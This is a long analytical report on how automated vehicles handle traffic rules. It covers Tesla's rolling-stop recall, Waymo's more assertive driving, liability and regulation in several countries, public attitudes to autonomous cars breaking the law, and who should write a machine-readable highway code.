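| Tesla crosses a junction on red | Not established; probably scene misread | No, except for some right turns |
| Tesla rolls through an all-way stop | Deliberate departure | Yes |
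| Tesla exceeds the limit to match traffic | Deliberate departure | Yes |

The rolling stops are the clearest case, because Tesla programmed them. In early 2022 it recalled nearly 54,000 cars whose test software let them pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The software did this only on slower roads when it detected no moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the feature, but removed it after meetings with NHTSA.

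Many human drivers follow almost exactly this rule at an empty junction. The absence of known crashes is weak evidence that the rule was safe, since a few months of driving by a small test fleet would reveal only a large increase in risk. The rule also works only if the sensors detect everyone. At the Michigan crossroads, a raised lawn hid vehicles approaching from the right, so a car could have detected nothing while another vehicle was coming. A full stop takes a few seconds longer but gives the car more time to find a cyclist it missed at first.

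For speed, the evidence against copying drivers is stronger, because it comes from decades of crashes. An automated car's faster reactions reduce the danger of speeding but do not eliminate it, and a car that keeps pace with speeding traffic does not lower the average speed as a law-abiding car would. The case for copying drivers is strongest where the law gives no number, such as which gap to accept in a left turn, because a car that accepts a normal gap breaks no rule.

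A petition now before NHTSA may provide a more direct test. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes the petition, which is supported by three videos and alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones while the lower limit is in force. In October the agency began evaluating whether to grant the petition and open an investigation. If the cars did speed because they missed the signs or had the wrong school hours, Tesla needs to correct their perception or maps. If they read the limit correctly but kept up with faster traffic, they were following human practice in a place where a child may step into the road.

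## Who is liable when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule

If a robotaxi speeds past a school, the police may want to penalise somebody, a regulator may want the software changed, and anyone the car injures will want compensation. The law handles each of these separately, under a different test. So a company might pay no fine for a violation, recall its whole fleet because of it, and win any resulting lawsuit.

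A robotaxi has no driver on board to ticket, so legislators have had to decide who takes the driver's place.

### Traffic penalties

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn but let it go because they had no way to ticket a car without a driver. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) lists illegal U-turns among the more human habits that Waymo's cars had begun to show.

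California's AB 1777 took effect on 1 July 2026. Under *Vehicle Code section 38752*, an officer who sees a car break a traffic law while it drives itself may issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer. The notice identifies the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate. The officer leaves it in the car with the registration papers, hands it to the manufacturer's staff or sends it later. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026).

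Under the section, a notice carries no fine and creates no presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may contest it. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed tickets, but late amendments weakened it, according to an article carried by ArcaMax. A leader of the Teamsters union, which represents many professional drivers, compared the result to a "courtesy note". According to Land Line, critics have also pointed out that the law doesn't specify what happens to a company that receives a notice.

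The DMV has since answered part of that criticism. In a statement reported by The Washington Times (2026), it said it will investigate after a notice and may restrict, suspend or revoke the permit of a company that can't fix the problem. A company that fails to forward a notice risks the same. So a robotaxi company pays nothing directly for a moving violation in California, but the violation adds to a record that could lead to the loss of its permit there.

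Texas and Arizona allow citations when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* makes the driving system the car's "operator" and has police cite the owner, or the company that holds the state's authorization. The Arizona Legislature's *Operation of autonomous vehicles* requires a company to state in writing that its driverless cars can obey traffic law, and whoever submits that statement may receive the citation.

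These laws are stricter on paper than in practice. By June 2026, Austin's police had issued only six citations to driverless cars for moving violations, according to Axios' *Ticketing robot cars comes with extra hurdles* (2026). Ticketing a human driver takes a few minutes, but to ticket a driverless car an officer must submit a sworn affidavit to the municipal court, which then has to work out which company representative to summon. A California notice carries no fine, but it at least reaches the agency that controls the permit.

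Liability for parking tickets is simpler, because the fine attaches to the vehicle. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports, from San Francisco transport agency data, that Waymo's cars received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first 200 days of 2026. Much of the recent increase occurred because Waymo's Bay Area fleet grew from over 800 cars in August 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

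The fines since January 2025 came to $957,008, or about $115 each. A company could treat that as the price of stopping where passengers want to get out. Waymo says it is working with the city and learning from the mistakes.

In Austin the totals are much smaller, and the published counts differ. Axios found 20 parking citations for Waymo up to the end of May, while Popa (2026), in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin*, reports 64 violations in tow-away zones alone by late July. A San Francisco supervisor wants to add fines for companies whose cars get in the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026).

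These penalties don't depend on where a car's constraints came from. A car that stops in a tow-away zone gets the same ticket whether it learned to do so from taxi drivers or relied on an out-of-date map.

### Permits and recalls

Permit conditions favor codified rules over the behavior of real drivers. Under the California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer must certify that it designed its system to comply with the Vehicle Code and local ordinances, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of the occupants or other road users. A company therefore needs a safety reason to let its cars exceed the speed limit, and the fact that other drivers speed is not enough.

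The manufacturer must also certify that it will supply updates by the date any change in traffic law takes effect. A car that learned its speeds only from drivers would have no data on a new limit the day it took effect, so in practice someone would have to enter the limit manually.

The California DMV can suspend a permit, and since April 2026 it can also impose narrower limits. The agency's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* mentions limits on fleet size, location, speed and weather. The ban keeping Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways is a restriction by location.

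The states, not NHTSA, enforce traffic law, but the federal agency can address lawbreaking indirectly by pressing a manufacturer to recall vehicles with a safety defect. Tesla's rolling-stop feature shows that a common driving habit can become such a defect when a company writes it into software.

Tesla released the feature in October 2020. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), a car would roll through an all-way stop only if it met seven conditions:

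- The owner had enabled the feature in the settings.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was moving below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- It had sufficient visibility on the approach.
- Every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less.

Tesla met with NHTSA about the feature on 10 and 19 January 2022, and on 20 January it decided to recall all 53,822 cars that had the software. The report lists the estimated percentage of cars with the defect as 100, because every car was working as Tesla had designed it. Tesla's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, states that the company "has decided that a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety exists".

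Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as proactive. Tesla acted before NHTSA had to prove anything, so no one ruled that a cautious rolling stop is unsafe, and another company could in principle contest the point. But Tesla gave up the feature the day after the second meeting, even though it could have cited 15 months of use without a known crash.

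Tesla disabled the rolling-stop feature with one software update, but the complaints continued. A year later, it recalled 362,758 cars because the same test software could behave unsafely around junctions, and Fortune (2023) lists failing to stop completely among the examples. NHTSA could read the conditions written into the feature and ask Tesla to switch it off. If a network has learned rolling stops from its training, the agency has to show this from the car's behavior, and the company has to retrain the network or add a separate check.

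### Breaking a traffic law as proof of negligence

Someone hurt in a crash usually has to prove that the other side was negligent, meaning it did not take reasonable care. American courts mainly consider how likely harm was, how severe it could be and how much trouble it would have been to prevent, according to Open Casebook's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*. Juries can disagree about all three.

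Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a statute can itself count as negligence. The *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), a summary of American injury law that many courts follow, applies the doctrine when a person breaks a statute without an excuse, the statute aims to prevent that type of accident, and the victim belongs to the group it protects. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* explains that the legislature has already specified how much care is enough, so the court can borrow its standard.

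Speed limits and stop signs fit the doctrine easily because they exist largely to prevent crashes. The doctrine fits less easily when a cyclist runs into a robotaxi standing at an unpaid parking meter, because the rule the company broke isn't meant to protect cyclists.

The victim must still show that the violation caused the injury. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence. California presumes negligence, but lets defendants answer that they did what a prudent person "who desired to comply with the law" would have done.

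The Restatement lists five excuses. One covers children and people with disabilities, and the other four could all apply to a car:

- The defendant took reasonable care in trying to comply, as when a car slows for every sign it can detect but a branch hides one.
- The defendant neither knew nor should have known the facts that made the law apply, such as a school holding classes on a Saturday.
- The authorities presented the requirement confusingly, for example with contradictory signs in a construction zone.
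- Complying would have been more dangerous than breaking the law, as when a car crosses a solid line to miss a child.

Courts may accept others. The equivalent list in the Restatement of 1965 was expressly not exclusive, as LSU's *The Role of Excuse* notes.

MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) argues that negligence per se could make automated cars more dangerous. A car merging onto a crowded highway might have to go 1 mph over the limit to reach the only safe gap. If the manufacturer would probably be liable for that, it has a reason to program the car never to exceed the limit, and the car may instead brake hard where no human driver expects it. The worry is reasonable, but the excuse for cases where compliance is more dangerous seems to apply here. After a crash, the manufacturer would have to prove that the gap was the only safe one, which would be easier for it than for a human driver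 because the car records its surroundings.

Both the first excuse and California's rebuttal to the presumption protect defendants who tried to comply. A company that coded its car to obey the speed limit can use them if the car misreads a sign, but a company that trained its car only to imitate drivers will find it much harder to show that the car was designed to obey the limit.

### Common practice as a defence

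Companies whose vehicles learn from drivers can argue instead that driving like everyone else is reasonable. Courts accept custom as evidence of reasonable care, but the defendant lost the most famous American case on the subject.

In March 1928, a storm along the Atlantic coast sank coal barges towed by two tugs, one of them the T.J. Hooper. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but the tugs had no working receivers. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held the owner of the tugs liable, even though few tug owners supplied receivers. He wrote that a whole industry may have been too slow to adopt a cheap precaution, and that some precautions are so necessary that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

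Liability is a reason not to copy human limitations in automated cars. If a company's car can measure an oncoming vehicle's speed but ignores it when turning left, the company would struggle to defend that by arguing that human drivers ignore it too.

Custom excused a breach of traffic law in *Tedla v. Ellman*, which New York's highest court decided in 1939. A statute required pedestrians on a highway to walk on the left, facing traffic. Anna Tedla and her brother walked on the right because traffic was far heavier on the other side, and a car hit them from behind. The court found that the statute had put an old custom into writing, and that the custom had always allowed people to change sides when the usual side was more dangerous, so it read the same exception into the statute.

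A company could cite this case to defend a car that crosses a line to pass a stopped truck, or that speeds up briefly to merge. The case would be less useful for defending ordinary speeding, because the court accepted the exception on the grounds that walking on the left would have been more dangerous that evening, not because many people walked on the right.

### Defective design

Victims can also sue the manufacturer under strict product liability, which requires them to show a defect but not carelessness. Wittenberg notes that this makes the case easier to prove than negligence. Experts quoted in the Daily Journal's *EV litigation, regulation will continue changing* (2024) expect product claims to overtake claims against negligent drivers once fully autonomous cars are common.

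American courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it makes the product less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Most people expect a car to stop for a stationary vehicle in clear weather, so this test may be enough to decide a simple crash case. Under the risk-utility test, the court weighs the design's dangers against its benefits, and in many states the victim must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented or reduced the harm. California has allowed victims to use either test since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under California's risk-utility test, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

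A product has a manufacturing defect when it fails to match its own design. A car may have one if a faulty sensor makes it drive at 70 mph when it was programmed to drive at 65. Software bugs fit this category less neatly, since every copy of the program has the same bug.

A manufacturer can be liable even when a human is supervising the system. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash. The driver was using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, and reaching for a dropped phone when the car went through a junction and hit a parked car, killing a woman standing beside it. Tesla's share of the damages, including punitive damages, came to about $243 million.

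### A robotaxi at 70 mph in a 65 zone

Suppose a robotaxi is moving with traffic at 70 mph on a highway with a 65 mph limit, and a car has broken down in its lane. The robotaxi takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². Whether the extra 5 mph matters depends on how far away the robotaxi is when it detects the stopped car.

| Distance when detected | At 65 mph | At 70 mph |
|---|---|---|
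| 100 m | Stops 25 m short | Stops 14 m short |
| 80 m | Stops 5 m short | Hits it at 20 mph |
| 60 m | Hits it at 32 mph | Hits it at 42 mph |

If the robotaxi detected the car at 80 metres, speeding caused the crash. If it detected the car at 60 metres, it would have hit the car even at the legal speed, but speeding made the impact harder, so the company could argue that it owes damages only for the extra harm. If it detected the car at 100 metres and still hit it, something other than speed went wrong. A victim therefore needs the robotaxi's sensor log as much as a record of its speed. In California, manufacturers must record at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision and keep the data for three years.

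A robotaxi that took its limit from codified rules would have been doing 65. It would have avoided the crash if it had detected the obstacle 80 metres ahead, but not 60. Having obeyed the limit doesn't settle the case, because a driver must also go slowly enough for the conditions, and 65 is too fast for a car that can detect an obstacle only 60 metres ahead. If the robotaxi was doing 70 because it missed a sign, the company can claim it made a reasonable attempt to comply, though the victim can still argue that the sign recognition was defective.

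If the robotaxi *learned from drivers*, nobody at the company chose 70 mph. The victim can point to the speed limit and claim negligence per se. The company can reply that 65 would have been more dangerous in that traffic. But the evidence that moderately slow driving causes crashes is weak, and the robotaxi could have kept to the right-hand lane. In a state where a violation is only evidence of negligence, the company can also show that most drivers were doing 70, which might persuade a jury. On the product claim, the victim can propose an obvious alternative design: the same network with a speed cap.

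A *hybrid* could resemble either case. If it combines a learned network with a hard cap at 65 mph, the case looks like the first one. But a company might write a rule that lets the car match surrounding traffic up to a set margin above the limit. The 10 per cent margin that the Dutch authority approved for Tesla's supervised system would allow 71 mph here. The victim's lawyer could then read the rule aloud to the jury. The company could cite any safety analysis it did before choosing the margin, and a regulator's approval would help, but neither would be a complete defence.

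In all three cases, the company can argue that the driver of the stopped car shares the blame, for instance for running out of fuel in a traffic lane. Most states would reduce the compensation accordingly. Because a robotaxi company often both develops the driving system and runs the fleet, a victim may be able to sue it as both manufacturer and operator.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines a standard based on drivers with one based on law. The government must publish safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than matching the average recorded driver, since so many drivers speed. A vehicle must also be able to drive itself legally, which the Act defines as driving with an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic infraction. A developer therefore can't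 justify routine speeding by showing that it is safe, though the definition allows for an occasional breach.

The company behind the vehicle, which the Act calls the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how it drives. Regulators can order it to correct a fault, make amends or pay a penalty. A person in the driving seat has immunity from most driving offences while the car drives itself. Under an older law, from 2018, the insurer compensates the victim of a crash that a self-driving car caused, without proof of negligence, and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if it is liable. In the speeding case, the insurer would pay the occupant of the stopped car first, leaving the companies to settle where the 70 mph came from.

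In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027 and to allow small pilot services without a safety driver from spring 2026.

Since July 2021, German law has required a driverless car that can't continue without breaking a traffic rule to put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere safe. The car then sends a human technical supervisor possible manoeuvres and the data needed to judge them. The supervisor can approve one, but the car must not carry out any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

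A German robotaxi behind the delivery truck from the rulebook example would stop and suggest crossing the solid line, but a person has to authorise the breach before the car can carry it out. A minute's delay does little harm behind a stopped truck. Asking a person would take too long when a decision must be made in half a second, and for those cases German law separately requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority.

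A German robotaxi may not legally drive at 70 in a 65 zone just because other cars do. If it did and hit someone, the registered keeper would be liable without proof of fault, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries in one crash. The keeper or its insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

### UN and EU rules

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without supervision, at up to 130 km/h. The system must comply with the traffic rules of the country where it is driving. The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles imposes a similar duty and limits approvals to a small series of each type. In 2025 the European Commission announced plans to widen approvals during 2026. The UN's vehicle forum scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a broader regulation for automated driving systems. The draft, like the British Act, uses a competent and careful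 human driver as its benchmark.

Tesla's supervised system falls under different rules because a human driver remains responsible. This is why it can have a 10 per cent margin over the speed limit even though driverless cars must obey the limit.

A new EU Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product, will also change the burden of proof for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Because the EU's approval rules require a fully automated car to obey traffic law, a design that makes the car speed might trigger this presumption.

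Another presumption is directly relevant to learned systems. The court must presume a defect if the victim shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut this presumption, but it benefits less than before from having a network that nobody can interpret.

### Whether written rules protect manufacturers

Codified rules clearly have the advantage on liability. A manufacturer that codes the traffic law and follows it avoids negligence per se, meets California's permit conditions and faces little risk of action by traffic police. It can still be found negligent, however. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* explains that breaking a safety standard proves negligence, while complying with one is only evidence of reasonable care. For example, a car that obeys the law can still be driving too fast for fog.

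It loses some of that advantage once the manufacturer writes down a departure from the law. A rule such as "roll through at up to 5.6 mph" proves that the company knew what the car would do and chose it, and juries can punish that choice. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages after evidence that Ford had known of inexpensive ways to make the Pinto's fuel tank safer and had delayed them to save money.

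If a network learns the same departure from the traffic rules, a victim would have no incriminating line of code to show the jury and might need expensive experts to prove that the habit exists. In some cases that will lead the victim to settle for less or give up, so learning the departure might seem safer for the company than coding it.

But the manufacturer can hardly claim that it didn't foresee the speeding. Speeding is common on American highways, and a company that trains on recordings of that traffic can count how often it happens in its own data. Its engineers will have discussed whether to filter it out, and a court can order the company to hand over those discussions. The company then has a foreseeable violation without the safety analysis that might have justified it. A written exception to the traffic rule at least gives its lawyers something to defend, such as Tesla's seven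 conditions.

Written rules also make it easier to defend a rare violation that prevents harm. A company that has ranked "avoid a collision" above "do not cross a solid line" can show the court the ranking, the log of what the car detected and the crash it avoided. If a learned network had made the car swerve, the company would have to reconstruct the reason afterwards.

The legal case for learning from drivers is strongest where the statute sets no numerical limit. If a robotaxi turns left across traffic and an oncoming car hits it, the question is whether the gap was reasonable. An engineer who picked four seconds because it seemed about right has little evidence to offer a jury. A company has good evidence of reasonable care if it measured thousands of turns, removed the ones that forced someone to brake, and set its car to accept only gaps that nearly all drivers would take. Accepting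 those gaps also doesn't conflict with an explicit rule, as it might if the case involved a speed limit or a stop sign.

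## What the public accepts and who should set the rules

A court may excuse a manoeuvre that frightens the person in front of the car. The closest thing to a field test of public tolerance took place in San Francisco in 2025, when Waymo's extremely cautious cars began to drive less cautiously and more like the city's taxis.

### Waymo's assertive driving

Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get past a stopped delivery truck, as a person would. In this case Waymo evidently ranks keeping traffic moving above obeying the line, though Ludwick did not say how long a car waits before crossing.

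Other incidents are harder to justify. The Waymo in San Bruno made its illegal U-turn beside a no-U-turn sign and in front of two police officers, and a Waymo employee apologised through the car's speaker. Another Waymo set off out of turn at a four-way stop and then changed lanes without signalling. Ludwick would not discuss particular incidents, so outsiders can't tell which of these manoeuvres Waymo intended and which were mistakes.

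Jennifer Jeffries, who had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos, liked the change. She used to avoid them for trips downtown, and one had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Marc Schreiber preferred the old version. While he was on a crosswalk, a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. Cossette Drossler makes rolling stops herself and doesn't want to sit behind a Waymo that stops fully on an empty street, but she doesn't entirely trust the car to judge when rolling is safe.

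These accounts can't measure public opinion. A reporter chose a handful of people, and nobody counted the rides and crossings that drew no comment. Schreiber still has to cross the street, but riders select themselves because anyone who disliked the new style could stop booking.

It is also unclear whether the change caused the complaints. Months before the incidents Bindley describes, Geoffrey Fowler of The Washington Post recorded more than a dozen Waymos driving past as he tried to use a marked crosswalk (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, reports that a later CNN investigation also found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but a collection of close calls doesn't show how often they happen. Waymo could compare riders' ratings before and after each software release, though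 those ratings would leave out pedestrians.

### Whether people blame a machine more

Experiments can separate a dislike of rule-breaking from a dislike of machines. *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, by Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues (January 2026), reports three experiments with British residents recruited online. In the first two, each participant read nine short illustrated stories in which a vehicle crosses the centre line of the road. In some stories the driver has to act at once, for example because a pedestrian steps out. Others are less urgent, such as when a tow truck has stopped ahead.

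The 129 people in the first experiment read about crossing a broken line, which is legal if it is safe. The 152 in the second read about crossing double solid lines, which the stories presented as illegal. Half of each group were told the driver was an autonomous system with an "impeccable safety record", and the other half were told it was a professional driver with the same record. Some participants read only stories that ended in a near miss, and the rest read only stories that ended in a collision with minor injuries. After each story, they rated how much they blamed the driver, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely).

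| Average blame, human and automated drivers combined | Near miss | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a broken line | 2.15 | 3.92 |
| Crossing double solid lines | 2.90 | 5.49 |

The outcome affected blame more than the law did. Blame was 1.8 points higher after a collision than after a near miss when the line was broken, and 2.6 points higher when it was solid. A solid line rather than a broken one raised blame by 0.8 points after a near miss and 1.6 points after a collision, though these figures are rougher because they compare two separate groups of people.

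Participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human for the same illegal crossing, and trusted it less. When the crossing was legal, they blamed the system more only in the urgent stories; when the vehicle was passing a tow truck or a cyclist, there was no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people take the decision to swerve for granted in an emergency and judge how well the driver carried it out, but otherwise judge the decision itself.

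One of the manoeuvres that Zhang and colleagues presented as illegal may have been legal. They treat crossing double solid lines as illegal in all circumstances, but rule 129 of the Highway Code lets drivers cross them to pass a stationary vehicle, such as the tow truck. The researchers did add a no-overtaking sign, and participants probably accepted that the manoeuvre was illegal. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to a car they believe is breaking the law than of what they think of this particular rule.

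Blaming a car for a crash is also different from wanting to forbid the manoeuvre. Someone might blame a car for hitting a reversing van and still want it to pass the tow truck when the road is clear. In the third experiment, the vehicle stayed in its lane. Across the studies, participants' general acceptance of automated cars could rise or fall depending on how the stories ended. The researchers favor allowing some discretion under formal rules.

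Earlier studies mostly find that people are harder on machines than on human drivers. In two studies, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers however difficult the situation was. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* reports the same pattern in five of six crash scenarios and a sharp reversal in the sixth, which a follow-up experiment linked to what people believed the car could do.

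The pattern also changes when a person shares control. *Public blame accidents on drivers more than their automated cars* (2019) reports that people blamed the human more than the machine when both had made mistakes. A supervised system like Tesla's may therefore attract less blame than a robotaxi that breaks the same rule, because the person in the driver's seat would take some of it.

### Whether people want automated cars to speed

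Answers to questions about speeding vary widely depending on who is asked and how. In January 2019 the RAC asked 2,201 motorists on its opinion panel three questions about exceeding the limit within the tolerance in police guidance, which is 10 per cent plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. The Scottish Law Commission published the results among the responses to a consultation on automated vehicles, which it ran jointly with its counterpart for England and Wales.

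| Reason for exceeding the limit | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| To help maintain traffic flow | 68% | 32% |
| To avoid braking too sharply for a lower limit | 75% | 25% |
| In the interests of safety, such as overtaking quickly to avoid a collision | 85% | 15% |

Each of the three questions includes a benefit, and none mentions anyone outside a car. The RAC might have got a different answer if it had asked whether a robotaxi should drive at 35 mph past the respondent's house. Of the 123 people and organisations that answered the commissions' own question on speeding, about 60 said automated vehicles should never speed, and a similar number would allow it in some situations. Neither group is a random sample of the public. Robohub asked specifically about city driving in an even less representative reader poll, *Should autonomous cars be allowed to speed?* (2014), and 33 per cent said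 the car should never exceed the limit.

The same person may answer differently as a driver and as a passenger. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which about 70 per cent of more than 2,000 British adults said they would be uncomfortable in a car with no human control at 70 mph, the motorway speed limit.

### Passengers, other drivers, and people on foot or on bicycles

Passengers seem to want a car that doesn't waste their time or scare them. Jeffries was pleased that Waymos had become more agile, but she called some passes "really close". In research that Zhang and colleagues review, passengers trusted an automated car more if it steered out earlier and left more room when overtaking. A car can satisfy both preferences legally, except where obeying the law causes the delay.

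Other drivers mostly want the car not to slow them down. The insurer Zurich told the commissions that automated vehicles unable to match the speed of legal traffic may frustrate other road users and make roads less safe. Drossler's objection to full stops on empty streets is similar. These drivers save time if the car bends a rule, but much of the added risk falls on people outside the car.

Pedestrians tend to want autonomous vehicles to follow traffic rules, even where few formal rules apply. In *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, Golchoubian and Azad (2025) asked 116 people how an autonomous golf cart should behave in spaces it shares with pedestrians. Participants expected the cart to follow common traffic rules when it met a group of pedestrians.

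The consultation asked two blunter questions about this conflict. The first was whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement. Of 124 respondents, 56 per cent would allow it to let an emergency vehicle pass and 52 per cent to avoid a collision, but only 37 per cent to keep traffic moving. In a small poll by Disability Equality Scotland, 28 people, or 80 per cent of those who responded, said it should never happen. One respondent asked whether the car would know that a deaf or blind person might be unaware of the emergency.

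The second question was whether a car may "edge through" pedestrians if somebody who doesn't move might be injured. About 60 of 125 respondents were strongly opposed, and about 30 argued in favor, mostly with conditions. Charles Fox, who studies how automated vehicles and pedestrians interact, used game theory to make the strongest case for it. He argued that if people learn that a car will always give way, they will always go first and the car will never get anywhere, so it needs to pose a small but credible threat.

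Waymo's complaint about passive cars gives this argument some support. But the threat needn't be injury, because Fox's reasoning works with any unpleasant consequence. Another respondent suggested an alarm or a spoken warning. A car can also creep forward to signal that it is about to go and still stop before it touches anyone.

### Speeds that owners choose

Owners usually choose to speed when a system lets them. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, followed 40 drivers from the Boston area for about four weeks in borrowed cars. One model had adaptive cruise control, which holds a speed the driver sets and slows for traffic ahead, and the other could also keep the car in its lane. *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* reports that drivers on limited-access highways were 24 per cent more likely to exceed the limit with these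 systems on.

| | Likelihood of speeding | Average excess when speeding |
|---|---|---|
| Driving manually | 77% | 6.1 mph |
| Adaptive cruise control | 95% | 7.0 mph |
| Cruise control with lane centering | 96% | 7.1 mph |

*Speeding Behavior While Using Adaptive Cruise Control and Lane Centering* reports the excess speeds. The systems may not have caused all the difference, because people tend to switch on cruise control when the road is clear and they want to go fast. But these drivers could have set the systems to the legal limit, and they seldom did.

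On roads with a 55 mph limit, drivers using cruise control averaged 63 mph, which is 8 mph or 15 per cent over the limit, according to Streetsblog (2021). The 10 per cent margin now in force for Tesla's system in Europe would have held them to 60.5 mph, so a cap of that kind restrains average drivers as well as reckless ones.

Owners are more willing to accept a reminder. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) found that seven in ten drivers whose cars display a warning when they exceed the speed limit leave the feature on, though they can ignore the warning without consequence.

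Transport Systems Catapult, a British innovation centre, warned the commissions that any tolerance for speeding would become the new limit, because manufacturers compete for buyers with these preferences. A company that held its cars to 30 mph would lose customers to one that allowed 35, even if most people would rather live in a town where every car did 30. Only a rule that binds all the companies can prevent that.

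### Whose habits count

Recorded driving gives more weight to people who drive more and none to people who don't drive. This makes it a less fair way to settle these disagreements than it might seem, even though it reflects what millions of people do instead of what a few officials prefer. Suppose a town has 100 adults, of whom 20 drive 15,000 miles a year each, 50 drive 3,000 and 30 don't drive. The first 20 supply two thirds of the miles. If they speed for half of their driving and the other 50 for a tenth, speeding makes up 37 per cent of the recorded miles, although the average driver speeds for only 21 per cent of their driving.

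A developer could correct this by giving each driver equal weight. But the 30 adults who don't drive and the town's children would still have no say, although they all have to cross its roads.

Some methods give rule-breakers even more influence. In the stop-sign example, the original form of constraint inference rejected "stop fully" if one driver in 100 rolled through the sign, even if the other 99 stopped.

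Recordings also preserve habits that few people would defend in public. *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (Tennant, Neels and colleagues, 2021) cites American research in which drivers were less likely to yield to pedestrians of some racial groups, and other work that found drivers of expensive cars less likely to give way. A network trained on such drivers could learn the racial bias without any data on race, if it can detect clothing, neighbourhood or anything else correlated with race.

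A company that sets the priorities itself can leave such habits out, but it then makes that choice privately. Waymo changed how its cars treat the people around them through software updates, and Schreiber discovered the change while on a crosswalk. Waymo has reasons to care what pedestrians think, because angry residents complain to the officials who control its permits, but its riders are the ones who pay it.

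### The digital highway code

In 2019, researchers and a self-driving company jointly called for a "Digital Highway Code", a public, complete and machine-readable set of traffic laws and conventions. Tennant and colleagues examine how such a code might affect the roads, drawing on the history of British and American traffic rules and on questions raised in more than 50 interviews with engineers, academics and policymakers.

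The researchers describe four layers of rules. Physics limits what a driver can do, the law sets what a driver must do, official advice covers what a driver should do, and custom is what drivers tend to do. The layers often conflict, and people use common sense to manage the conflicts. In an earlier survey by one of the researchers, 88 per cent of 8,971 respondents in 15 countries agreed that the road has unwritten rules.

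The Highway Code, for example, tells drivers to flash their headlights only to show that they are there, but many British drivers flash them to invite someone else to go first. A person can take the flash as an invitation and still check that the other driver meant it. An engineer has to decide in advance whether an autonomous car may act on a flash, and that decision applies at every junction.

Tennant and colleagues expect software to affect the rules themselves. It could flatten the layers of rules into one, harden rules that are now open to interpretation, and standardise rules that differ from place to place. Discussing Waymo's trouble with police directing traffic by hand, Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that driving is a social activity as well as a legal one, and that people improvise an order when the usual one breaks down.

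The argument for democratic debate rests mainly on what happened when cars arrived. The Royal Automobile Club and the Automobile Association advertised inside the covers of the first Highway Code in 1931. The Code's architect, Mervyn O'Gorman, was vice-chairman of the Royal Automobile Club and wanted tolerance for drivers who sped and more control over how pedestrians crossed. In the United States, car interests helped turn streets that everyone had shared into roads where pedestrians could be "jaywalkers". These changes favored drivers and were often made with little public debate.

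Tennant and colleagues fear that the same thing will happen again. Some enthusiasts for self-driving cars already want pedestrians to behave more predictably, or to carry radio tags that sensors can detect. One computer scientist at a self-driving company told the researchers that "these systems educate people", and asked why, if the company's rules were good, the law shouldn't change to follow them.

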